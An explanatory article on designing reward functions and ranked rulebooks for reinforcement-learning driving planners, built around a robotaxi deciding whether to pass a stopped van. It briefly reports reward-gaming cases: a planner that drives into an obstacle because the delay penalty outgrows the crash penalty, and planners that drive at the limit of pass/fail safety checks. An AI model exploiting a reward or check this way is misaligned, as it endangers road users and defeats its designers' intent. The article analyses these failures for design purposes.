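# Reward functions for reinforcement-learning planners in autonomous vehicles: encoding behavioural priorities within the operational design domain

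## What a reward function does in a driving planner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score. Such programs have beaten world champions at Go and drone racing, and research on using the method in self-driving cars has grown quickly over the past decade (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*). In a self-driving car, the learner is usually the planner, the part that decides what the vehicle does next. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that the designers write before training starts. When a planner starts with no prior knowledge of driving, this formula is the only description of good driving it gets, so if the formula leaves out solid centre lines, the planner is not penalised for crossing them.

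The running example is a robotaxi that drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h. A delivery van has stopped in the taxi's lane, beside a solid centre line, so the taxi must either wait or cross the line to get past. Human drivers make this choice without much thought, but a trained planner makes it according to the numbers that someone put into its reward function.

### State, action, reward, return

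Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, often a fraction of a second long. At each step the planner receives the *state*, a description of the scene that gives the taxi's position and speed and the positions of the van, the oncoming cars and the lane markings. It then picks an *action*, such as braking or steering left. The *policy* is the learned mapping from states to actions, in practice a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The simulator moves the scene forward by one step, and the reward function turns the result into a single number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from a starting scene to an end point, such as the taxi reaching the end of the street, crashing or running out of time.

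The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it by plain addition. For an episode of $n$ steps,

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Here $G$ is the return and $r_1$ is the reward for the first step. The reward function computes $r_1$ from the state before the step, the action, and the state that follows. Training searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode could go.

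Suppose, for illustration, that the taxi's reward is +10 for reaching the end of the street, −0.1 for every second of delay, −5 for crossing a solid line and −100 for a collision. Crossing at once loses 5 points for the line and 0.5 for an assumed five-second delay, which leaves a return of 4.5. Waiting $T$ seconds for the van to leave gives $10 - 0.1T$. The two are equal at 55 seconds, so a taxi that could foresee the van's departure would wait up to 55 seconds and cross the line if the wait would be longer. Now add a 1% chance that the pass ends in a collision. The expected return of passing drops by about 1.1 points, and the break-even wait rises from 55 to 66 seconds. The taxi would therefore accept a 1% chance of a crash to avoid waiting longer than 66 seconds, a trade-off that whoever chose the four reward values probably made without noticing.

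Most training also applies a *discount*, which multiplies each reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step it lies in the future. The discount can change which action the planner chooses. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 60% of its value. The delay penalty in the example is 0.02 per step, so its discounted total can never exceed $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$ points, however long the taxi waits. That is less than the 5-point penalty for crossing the line. Only the ten points at the end of the street could still make crossing worthwhile, and the discount reduces those too.

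The policy runs through many episodes while a second network learns to predict the return from each state. The training algorithm makes an action more likely in similar states if it turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the two algorithms that Li and colleagues find dominant in recent work on driving, does this in small, stable updates.

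### What the planner puts out, and what it knows beforehand

The classic driving system is a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and lanes, the planner chooses the motion, and a controller works the steering, throttle and brakes. Many newer systems are *end-to-end*, meaning that one network turns camera images into a planned motion, but that network is often still divided into perception and planning. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026), for instance, splits its network into these two parts and uses a separate controller to follow the plan.

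*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes three levels of planning at which researchers have applied reinforcement learning. A policy can choose a manoeuvre from a short list (keep the lane, change lanes, yield) and leave the execution to other software. It can output a trajectory, a series of future positions and headings for the controller to track. Or it can issue the control commands itself. *DriveZero*, by Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi (2026), describes a planner of this third kind, which sets the steering rate and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) five times a second. The level affects what a policy can learn from a reward. A policy that only chooses manoeuvres can learn little from a penalty on jerky steering, because other software does the steering.

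Planners also differ in what they have learned before reinforcement learning begins. The usual way to train a driving network is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Its weakness is that each recording shows only what actually happened. Once the car drifts into a situation that isn't in the recordings, the network has no example to follow, and small errors build up.

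Reinforcement learning can replace imitation or come after it. The policy in *DriveZero* started from random values and trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, with up to 196,608 simulated worlds running at once; human drives supplied only the starting scenes and the destinations. The chip company NVIDIA describes the other route in a tutorial, *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed-Loop with NVIDIA Alpamayo*. There a large model first learns from logged driving and reinforcement learning then fine-tunes it. The suggested first reward has four terms:

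| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1.0 |
| Any collision | −10.0 |
| Leaving the road | −5.0 |
| Distance from a reference trajectory | −0.01 |

None of the four covers lane markings. As long as the simulator counts the oncoming lane as road, a planner trained from scratch on this reward would cross the solid line whenever the way was clear. A planner that has already imitated human drivers may well keep their habit of staying behind it, though the reward does little to protect the habit once crossing brings more progress. (NVIDIA offers the recipe as a starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe.)

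Rowe's group and the Xiaomi team both use a hybrid approach. Because reinforcement learning on camera images takes an extremely large amount of computation, they train a small "teacher" policy on a structured description of the scene, then have a camera-based "student" network copy the teacher. The reward therefore affects the student only through what the teacher learned from it.

### The operational design domain

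A reward function only has to rank what can happen within the operational design domain (ODD). The standard SAE J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

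Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes that wording and objects that it never defines "operating condition" or "restriction". Shakeri instead starts from the operational domain, meaning all the surroundings in which vehicles drive, and treats the ODD as the subset in which one system can operate safely. The newer standard ISO 34503 lists attributes for describing such conditions. Shakeri considers the standard misnamed because it classifies the operational domain in general, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever engineers alter the sensors or the design.

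In this scheme, an ODD specification is a list of statements, each with an attribute, a relation and a value. In Shakeri's example, the road type is motorway, pedestrians are absent, and the speed stays under 60 km/h. The designer of a reward for a vehicle with this ODD could reasonably leave out people who step into the road from behind a parked van, but the robotaxi's designer could not, because the taxi is meant to operate on city streets with pedestrians and stopped vans.

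### Simulated traffic

A planner that learns by trial and error must make its errors where they do no harm, so nearly all of this training happens in simulation. The simulation must be *closed-loop*, meaning that the planner's actions change what happens next. The hard part is deciding how the other road users in the simulation should behave.

*Log replay* moves the surrounding traffic exactly as it moved in a recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but do not react to the robotaxi. If the taxi pulls out around the van, a replayed oncoming car will not brake, even where a real driver would. A recorded car that enters late may also appear on top of a taxi that has left its recorded path, so the Xiaomi simulator releases such cars only while the taxi is within 5 metres of its recorded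 position.

One alternative is to use simple rule-based drivers that keep a set gap to the car in front. Another is *self-play*, in which copies of the policy being trained also drive the other cars. The oncoming car then has its own destination and reward, and both drivers have to learn what to do when they meet beside the van. Rowe and colleagues value self-play because the traffic changes as the policy improves and keeps producing dangerous encounters that are very rare in human recordings.

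Three test environments are very common in this literature. CARLA is a simulator that renders streets from hand-made 3D models. Its images are realistic enough for camera-based planners, but it renders them slowly. nuPlan is a benchmark that starts 15-second scenarios from real driving logs and scores the planner from 0 to 100 on progress, safety, compliance and comfort. NAVSIM uses sensor data from real drives and scores a short planned trajectory, with traffic that does not react to the planner.

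Results depend heavily on how the other cars behave. *DriveZero* reports that, on one standard set of nuPlan scenarios, the recorded human drive scores 93.5 when the other cars follow the recording and 80.3 when rule-based drivers control them. The human's path is the same in both cases, but in the second it no longer fits the traffic around it.

### Why driving has no given reward

In Go the rules supply the score: a program wins or it loses. No rule book supplies one for driving, and Knox and colleagues give several reasons. Driving has many attributes. They list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience and effects on everybody outside the car, and the designer has to measure each one and then fold them all into a single number. (Abouelazm's review sorts driving objectives into four groups: safety, progress, comfort and compliance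 with traffic rules.)

Designers must also decide whose interests the number should reflect. When the taxi is behind the van, the passenger wants to get moving and the operator wants the next fare. The oncoming cyclist wants the taxi to stay put, and the authority that painted the line presumably wants drivers to obey it. The weight each deserves may differ from city to city, so a reward that suits one may be wrong for another. Knox's group also found no research on how to measure whether one reward function serves such a set of people better than another. As far as they could tell, designers train a policy, watch it drive and adjust the reward, with no agreed procedure.

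Finally, much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end. A planner that makes five decisions a second makes 6,000 in a 20-minute ride, and a single reward at the destination gives little indication of which ones mattered. Designers may therefore add *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. But this can discourage good driving, as when a bonus for staying central counts against the taxi leaving the van plenty of room. Delay penalties can backfire too. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a blocked road on which the penalty for standing still eventually exceeds the penalty for a crash, so driving into the obstacle earns the higher return.

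### Who uses it on public roads

Several companies say that they train road-going planners with reinforcement learning. They disclose very different amounts about the reward.

Waymo runs driverless taxis and has passed 200 million autonomous miles. The company says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the software receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions". An evaluation system called the Critic supports this training and, by Waymo's account, checks for problems with safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. These criteria give some idea of the company's priorities, but neither account discloses the reward's terms, their weights or their order of priority, so an outsider cannot work out how long a Waymo taxi would wait behind the van.

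Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, and the driver remains responsible. The release notes for version 14.3, which the news site Electrek reproduced in April 2026, list an upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage of training. The same line appears in the notes for version 14.3.4 in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). The notes attribute improvements in many driving scenarios to this stage but give no details of the reward.

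Xiaomi has disclosed far more. *DriveZero* gives the full reward for the policy that the team tested on nuPlan: a penalty of 1 for a collision, a larger penalty for leaving the road, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal, and a small reward at each step for driving quality, which is the product of six scores. Over a 22-second episode, flawless driving earns a total of 1 point from the driving-quality reward, equal in size to the penalty for one collision. The team has also run the planner on a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road. It retrained the policy for that version on its own driving logs, with self-play switched on, but does not say whether the reward stayed the same.

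NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that went through reinforcement learning after its initial training, for commercial use in robotaxis and other vehicles. The offer doesn't show that any car on the road runs the model, and the four-term reward in the tutorial is a teaching example, not evidence of the reward used in a deployed vehicle. The British company Wayve is relevant mainly for its history. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the company's first demonstration was a car that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. Co-founder Alex Kendall describes it as a breakthrough in reinforcement learning at the time.

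## From the operational design domain to an ordered list of requirements

An ODD describes where a vehicle may drive, but not how it should drive there. A designer who knows that the robotaxi will encounter stopped vans and solid centre lines still has to work out what it must do about them, and which requirements take priority when it cannot satisfy them all.

### What the robotaxi's ODD brings in

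*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) derives required behaviour from a six-layer model of the driving environment. The layers are road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The paper uses them to distinguish highways, cities and freight hubs, and lists the behaviours each requires, 21 in total. A behaviour becomes a testable requirement once it has conditions and a pass mark. For example, an engineer can test "change lanes to avoid an obstacle" once it specifies rain, a speed of 105 km/h, a two-second gap to move into and a limit on harsh acceleration.

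Their urban list has eight entries: signals, stop signs, speed zones, yielding, avoiding people at crossings, protected turns, unprotected left turns and negotiating junctions. It does not include passing a stopped vehicle. The closest entry, the lane change, is on the highway list and applies only where the road layout and signs permit it. They call the list illustrative, so the omission is not a serious fault, but it is a good reason to check any ready-made list against the streets where the vehicle will drive.

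For the robotaxi, the exercise gives roughly this:

| ODD statement | What it brings in | What the designer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | Pedestrians, cyclists, buses, stopped vans, emergency vehicles; signals, crossings, right of way, centre lines | Motorway merging, loading docks |
| Up to 50 km/h | Posted limits, speed suited to conditions, stopping from 50 km/h | Driving at motorway speeds |
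| Dry or wet | Friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4 (illustrative) | Ice |
| No snow | A safe stop if snow begins to fall | Normal driving on snow |

The friction coefficient is the greatest braking force divided by the vehicle's weight, and it determines how far ahead the taxi must be able to see. With half a second to react, the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h on the dry road and 32 metres on the wet one. On snow, with a coefficient of 0.2, it would need 56 metres. (All these figures are illustrative.)

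*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives a simpler formula for Rule 125 of the UK Highway Code, which advises drivers to suit their speed to the conditions. It multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. The formula therefore gives a wet road at night the same stopping distance as the worse of those two conditions alone, even though darkness can delay the detection of an obstacle and the wet road then lengthens braking.

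The 50 km/h in the ODD applies to the taxi and the posted limit, but other drivers may go faster. If passing the van takes five seconds (again an illustrative figure), an oncoming car covers 69 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 97 metres at 70 km/h. A requirement for a clear gap therefore has to allow for speeding drivers.

Traffic law is harder to turn into a list, because a driver's duties depend on the situation and the jurisdiction. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which a large language model finds the legal provisions that apply to a traffic scenario and converts them into driving requirements. It warns that the variety of scenarios and provisions can easily lead the model to invent laws, so a designer would want a lawyer to check the output.

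Exceptions to traffic rules are a further difficulty. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that stores each rule with its exceptions. The rule against crossing a solid line, for example, has an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. The delivery van is not stalled, but it may not move for some time, so the designer must decide whether the exception covers it. If it does, a careful crossing complies fully with the rule. Otherwise, crossing is a violation, and the taxi may commit it only to satisfy a more important requirement. The rest of the example assumes that crossing is a violation.

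Gaps in the ODD lead to gaps in the requirements. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, write the ODD in a configuration language so that software can check it. Their template has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so anyone creating an ODD from it must choose one. They also use a *restrictive* definition, in which only the listed conditions belong to the ODD, rather than a *permissive* one, which includes everything except the listed exclusions. If the robotaxi's ODD were permissive and excluded only snow, a flooded street would be inside it and would need its own requirements.

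Experts usually write the ODD early in development. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) doubt that experts can foresee how conditions combine, and compute the ODD from recorded data instead. Their method scores a new condition against each recorded one, with a higher score the closer the two are, and combines the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if that number reaches a threshold. They tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case. For the robotaxi, it might reveal that the records hardly cover wet streets at night. It could not supply the requirements, because a record of where a system has operated does not show what it ought to do there.

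### Reaching the limits

An ODD also creates a requirement for the moment when it stops applying. Shakeri cites the two responses named in ISO 34503: the system can ask a human to take over, or it can carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which for a car usually means coming to a stop somewhere reasonably safe. A taxi with nobody at the wheel has only the manoeuvre. If snow starts to fall while it is behind the van, reaching the destination no longer counts as progress, and the taxi should look for a safe place to stop. (Detecting the change is a job for run-time monitoring.)

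A vehicle can also stay within its ODD and still face a choice that its designers never settled. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) proposes *value-aligned* ODDs for such cases. These add a ranking of values to the usual operating conditions and specify when the vehicle may act on that ranking and when it must pass the decision to someone else. In the van example, such an ODD might let the taxi cross the line by itself if it can see the whole gap, but require it to ask a remote operator if the van blocks its view. The proposal is conceptual so far, and it depends on someone being available to answer in time.

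### Rulebooks

Once the requirements exist, somebody has to state which matter more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the format used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Aptiv.

An *outcome* is a complete course of events, including the movements of all other road users. A *rule* is a function $r$ that assigns each outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the number could be the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the car's maximum excess speed. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

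They prefer graded measures because they expect the car to break rules sometimes. A rule that only records whether a collision happened does not reward the planner for braking once a collision is unavoidable, whereas a rule that measures impact energy still favours the slower impact. For the same reason, they treat no outcome as forbidden, so that the car can choose the least bad option when every option is bad.

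A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a *preorder*, a ranking in which two rules may be tied or incomparable. The ranking must be transitive, so if collision avoidance ranks above clearance and clearance ranks above comfort, then collision avoidance ranks above comfort.

The preorder on rules induces an order on outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

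where $r' > r$ means that $r'$ has the higher priority. In words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on some more important rule. If this holds in one direction only, one outcome is strictly better. If it holds in both directions, the outcomes tie, which Censi and colleagues prove can happen only when they score the same on every rule. If it holds in neither direction, the outcomes are incomparable. When the rules form a single line without ties or gaps, the result is the lexicographic order: compare the outcomes on the top rule and go down to the next only if they tie.

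Under this definition, avoiding a lower-priority violation, however large, never justifies increasing a higher-priority one. If clearance ranks above delay, coming one centimetre too close is worse than waiting an hour. A designer who finds this unreasonable has to change the clearance measure, for example by ignoring the first few centimetres of shortfall, because the ranking has no weights to adjust.

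The gaps are deliberate, so that a regulator can fix a few priorities and leave the others to manufacturers. Any behaviour that respects the fixed priorities complies. But a planner has to choose one behaviour, so Censi and colleagues have developers fill the gaps until the order is total.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires from the start that any two rules be either ranked or equal in priority. The controller first looks for a way to drive that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it uses this ordering to decide which rules to relax, and keeps the violations as small as it can. The paper also uses the method to grade finished drives, failing a drive if the controller can find another that violates the priority structure less.

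### Refining a rulebook without undoing it

Censi and colleagues define three operations for making a rulebook more specific, and prove that each preserves all of the original rulebook's strict preferences between outcomes.

*Priority refinement* adds a ranking between rules that had none. It keeps the existing rankings, so an outcome that was preferred to another because of a more important rule is still preferred.

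*Aggregation* merges two rules of equal rank into one, for instance $a\,r_1 + b\,r_2$ with positive weights $a$ and $b$. A designer might merge clearance on the left with clearance on the right in this way. Before the merger, two outcomes could be incomparable if each was better on a different rule, but now their ranking depends on the weights. An outcome that is better on one rule and no worse on the other is still better, because the combined measure rises with both.

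*Augmentation* adds a rule below all the others. The new rule has an effect only when two outcomes tie on every existing rule, so a comfort rule added this way affects only the choice between equally safe and lawful ways past the van.

Adding a rule higher up carries no such guarantee. Suppose a city adds "stay out of the cycle lane" above clearance. A drive that used the cycle lane to keep well away from a parked car may have ranked above one that stayed out of the lane and passed closer, but the new rule may reverse that order. Reversing an existing priority can have the same effect. Anyone who tested or approved the old rulebook would have to recheck the affected cases.

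### Wait, cross or squeeze past

Suppose that the taxi has three options at the van. It can wait. It can cross the solid line through a clear gap in the oncoming traffic. Or it can stay in its lane and squeeze past with too little clearance. A small rulebook for the choice has five rules, with the following illustrative violation measures:

| Option | Collision | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Still blocked after a minute | Time lost |
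|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 s or more |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 20 m | 0 | 5 s |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 | 8 s |

If collision ranks at the top, time lost ranks at the bottom, and the three rules in between are unranked, then every pair of options is incomparable, because each option breaks exactly one of those three rules. Time lost cannot decide between the options because it ranks below the rules they break. A taxi could therefore take any of the three options and comply with this rulebook.

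Censi and colleagues consider a very similar case, in which a stationary obstacle sits beside a lane boundary. They rank not getting blocked above both lane keeping and clearance. Applied to the van, this ranking makes waiting the worst option but doesn't decide between crossing the line and squeezing past. That requires a priority between clearance and lane keeping. The taxi crosses if clearance ranks higher and squeezes past if lane keeping does. When Censi and colleagues gave both orderings to the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe, it planned a path across the lane boundary with clearance first and a tight path inside the lane with lane keeping first.

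The drawback of ranking blockage that high is that, when no gap appears, squeezing past the van beats waiting even if the van leaves only a few centimetres of room. A more cautious order for the robotaxi would be clearance, then blockage, then the line. Crossing the line then beats waiting, and waiting beats squeezing past. If an oncoming car is close, the order stays the same but the violation measures change. Crossing now breaks the clearance rule as well, so waiting becomes the best option.

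The blockage rule gives a yes or no because a finely graded measure near the top of an order makes the rules below it almost irrelevant. If the blockage rule counted seconds of delay in the version that ranks it above clearance and the line, the three-second difference between crossing the line and squeezing past would decide the choice before either of those rules was considered.

### Disputes over the order

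Progress usually ranks near the bottom of the order. The illustrative order for a city taxi in Censi's paper has human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios with ranked rules, also gives progress and comfort the lowest priority by default. Taken literally, such an order would keep the taxi behind an abandoned van indefinitely, because waiting breaks no rule except progress. Shinde and colleagues instead treat safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as unranked constraints that apply at the same time, and call efficiency a first-class requirement of commercial service. This fairly describes what operators want, but it doesn't determine whether the taxi should wait behind the van or pass it.

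Much of this disagreement disappears once the designer treats being stuck separately from losing time, as the van's rulebook does. Nearly everyone would let a taxi cross a solid line if it would otherwise be stuck until the evening, but not just to save three seconds.

Other parts of the order vary too. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a planner that works with 25 ranked rules. Staying on the drivable surface and obeying traffic lights are at priority level 7, while comfort limits on jerk and sideways acceleration are at level 1. Yielding to traffic with priority is also at level 1, which is hard to justify under traffic law. Two of the 25 rules, for turn signals and lane choice, are at the same level but are placeholders that no drive can violate.

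The sharpest dispute is over how blame should affect the ranking of collisions. Censi and colleagues tested a planner whose car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it was bound to hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and measured them by impact speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

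The case for ranking by fault is that a car which keeps to its lane is predictable, and that a company should not program it to cause one accident in order to soften another that somebody else has caused. However, the car in the experiment chose the faster impact. A strict order makes this problem worse, because the planner must then put avoiding any collision that would be its own fault, even a scrape, ahead of avoiding any collision caused by others, however severe. Rule H1 of the UK Highway Code instead gives more responsibility for reducing danger to those who can do more harm, so a taxi has more responsibility than a cyclist. A designer can reduce the conflict by ranking serious injury first, whoever is to blame, and using fault only to choose between equally harmful outcomes.

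Censi and colleagues want national or even global regulations, developed after an informed public debate, to set the priorities on safety and liability, rather than leaving the choice to engineers. Their own cars ran on about 15 rules. They estimate that fully covering the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. A parliament could plausibly debate the order of a dozen groups, but it could hardly rank 200 rules pair by pair. A partial order lets it set only the few priorities it cares about.

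The law already provides part of a ranking. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), which examines how to adapt a British self-driving car for the United States, sorts traffic rules into four levels by how binding they are. These levels help resolve conflicts between a firm duty and a piece of advice, but not between two firm duties.

Rakow and colleagues propose consulting the people affected. Developers start with cautious guesses about what each group values, model how the vehicle encounters these people, and use simulation to find situations where the values conflict. They then show those situations to the groups concerned and revise the guesses. In one example, a cyclist feels intimidated by a vehicle that passes at a legal distance. Showing cyclists such a pass in different light and on different road surfaces could reveal that noise or splashing water bothers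 them, and an engineer who had read only the traffic code would not have listed splashing as a concern. The method leaves open what to do when the cyclist and the passenger behind the van want different things.

Researchers also disagree on whether the order may change from place to place or from minute to minute. Many regional differences do not require a change in order. For example, British law forbids turning at a red light and some American rules allow it, but this difference changes the content of a rule without changing its rank. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook for all regions, to which each region adds its own rules and priorities. If a region uses the three operations to make these additions, they preserve every preference in the base rulebook.

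Chang and colleagues also let the ranking depend on the situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules about which side of the road to use. They would give more weight to being predictable in dense traffic, and to keeping a distance when a car has weak brakes. These examples are sensible, but each reverses an existing priority, so the guarantee that comes with the three operations no longer applies and someone has to check the new order separately. On a wet street, the designer may be able to keep the ranking and lengthen the required following distance instead.

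### How well rulebooks match people's judgements

Two studies have compared rulebooks with what people consider reasonable driving, using the same data. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed people pairs of videos of a car driving through the same scenario in two different ways, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The 65 participants, who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

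Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the participants' answers. It left 118 pairs incomparable, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the right against clearance on the left. On the other pairs, it agreed with the majority 78.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the typical participant agreed with the majority 84.1% of the time, so 100% is not a realistic target. In 180 of the pairs, the majority was 60% or less.

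Chang and colleagues tested their own order on the same pairs. Their 19 rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. Safety-critical rules came first, followed by road compliance, rules that enhance safety (such as clearance), predictability and precautionary measures. This order agreed with the majority on 80.9% of pairs. They list 78.4% for the rulebook of Helou and colleagues, with a decision tree filling its gaps, and 82.3% for a random forest, a statistical model trained on the answers. The margins of error overlap, so the data do not show which of the three is best. Still, an order written down in advance can come close to a model fitted to people's answers, and people can read and debate it, unlike the random forest.

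Choosing a separate order for each scenario, with the safety-critical group always on top, raised agreement to about 86%. This supports the view that people's priorities depend on the situation. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, though, because each scenario has only about 18 pairs and the order appears to have been scored on the same pairs used to select it. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to restore clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. So fault seems to matter to ordinary drivers as well as to lawyers, at least when nobody gets hurt.

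These percentages are weaker evidence for the van case than they appear. Both rulebooks rank staying on the correct side of the road above clearance to other vehicles, so they would have the taxi squeeze past the van rather than cross the line. Agreement on 80% of all pairs does not show that people would endorse this choice. Chang and colleagues also left progress out of their test because of limits in the data. They argue that rules of such low priority would not have worsened the result. That may be true of the total score, but a test without progress cannot show whether progress belongs at the bottom. The simulation had sunny weather, no bicycles, no traffic lights and traffic that never reacted to the car. The participants were all experienced drivers, so the results do not include the views of people who only walk or cycle.

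The wording of a rule can matter about as much as its rank. In one variant, Chang and colleagues changed the rule about the correct side of the road so that it checked only the car's centre point instead of its whole outline. If the taxi passed the van with two wheels over the solid line, it would break the original rule but fully comply with the variant. With this change, agreement fell from 81% to 79%, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs, and a different rule decided the result in 171.

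## Measuring safety, comfort, progress and rule compliance

A priority order compares measures of violation, so a poorly chosen measure can defeat the purpose of a well-designed order. A reward function also needs measures that a simulator can compute at every step and that reflect small improvements in driving, so that the planner can learn from them.

Designers usually divide each measure by a maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. (How to weight the results against each other is a separate problem.)

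### Collisions

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites twelve papers that use one. This penalty is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h.

One remedy is to scale the penalty by speed. The review quotes the formula $-x(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the car's speed at impact and $x$ is a constant. With speed in metres per second, a crash at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) costs 44 times as much as one at 2 m/s. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use a much flatter formula:

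$$-\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

If the maximum speed $v_{\max}$ is 14 m/s, the penalty for the fast crash is only 1.75 times the penalty for the slow one. The squared formula is closer to the physics, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. But it also penalises one fast crash as much as 44 slow ones, which is hard to accept if the slow ones involve pedestrians. The flat formula keeps the penalty for slow collisions high but gives the planner less reason to brake once an impact is unavoidable.

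Both formulas use only the car's own speed. If the taxi pulls out at 5 m/s and meets an oncoming car at 14 m/s, the impact speed is 19 m/s, but the penalty is still based on 5 m/s. If another driver runs into the taxi while it waits behind the van, the flat formula still applies half the maximum penalty. Using the relative speed would solve the first problem. Some designs in the review also set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others use the damage that the simulator calculates, but damage is very hard to determine for a real crash.

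### Time to collision

A collision penalty comes too late to distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. Many rewards therefore add a term for *time to collision* (TTC), the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A taxi 28 metres from the van and approaching it at 14 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. Reward functions usually penalise a TTC below some threshold, with a penalty that is either constant or proportional to 1/TTC. For vehicles on crossing paths, Abouelazm and colleagues use a logarithmic penalty instead, which rises from 0 at 7 seconds to about 0.54 at 2 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. They compute TTC in two dimensions, from circles drawn around the vehicles, and assume the worst case, in which both vehicles accelerate towards each other.

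The 2024 review prefers TTC to *headway*, the gap divided by the car's own speed, because a small TTC always indicates an urgent situation and a small headway may not. That is true, but a large TTC does not mean the situation is safe, so a reward that relies on TTC alone permits tailgating as long as the speeds match. If the taxi follows two metres behind another car and both travel at 14 m/s, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, but headway is 0.14 seconds, which is plainly too short.

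TTC also requires an object with a definite position and shape. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, gives the example of a flock of birds, an obstacle with no clear boundary.

Many benchmarks reduce TTC to pass or fail, which causes problems when a model or planner is optimised against it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, trained a model to generate trajectories that match a requested NAVSIM score. At first, requesting a higher score made the overall result worse. The best-scoring trajectories tend to lie at the pass mark, because a car makes more progress the closer it drives to the limit, and the model's trajectories often failed the check. They replaced the single TTC label with the projected collision time at each future time step, and the label for staying on the road with a similar series. A reinforcement-learning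 planner that maximises progress under a pass/fail check has the same incentive to drive at the limit, although *FlowR2A* does not itself use reinforcement learning.

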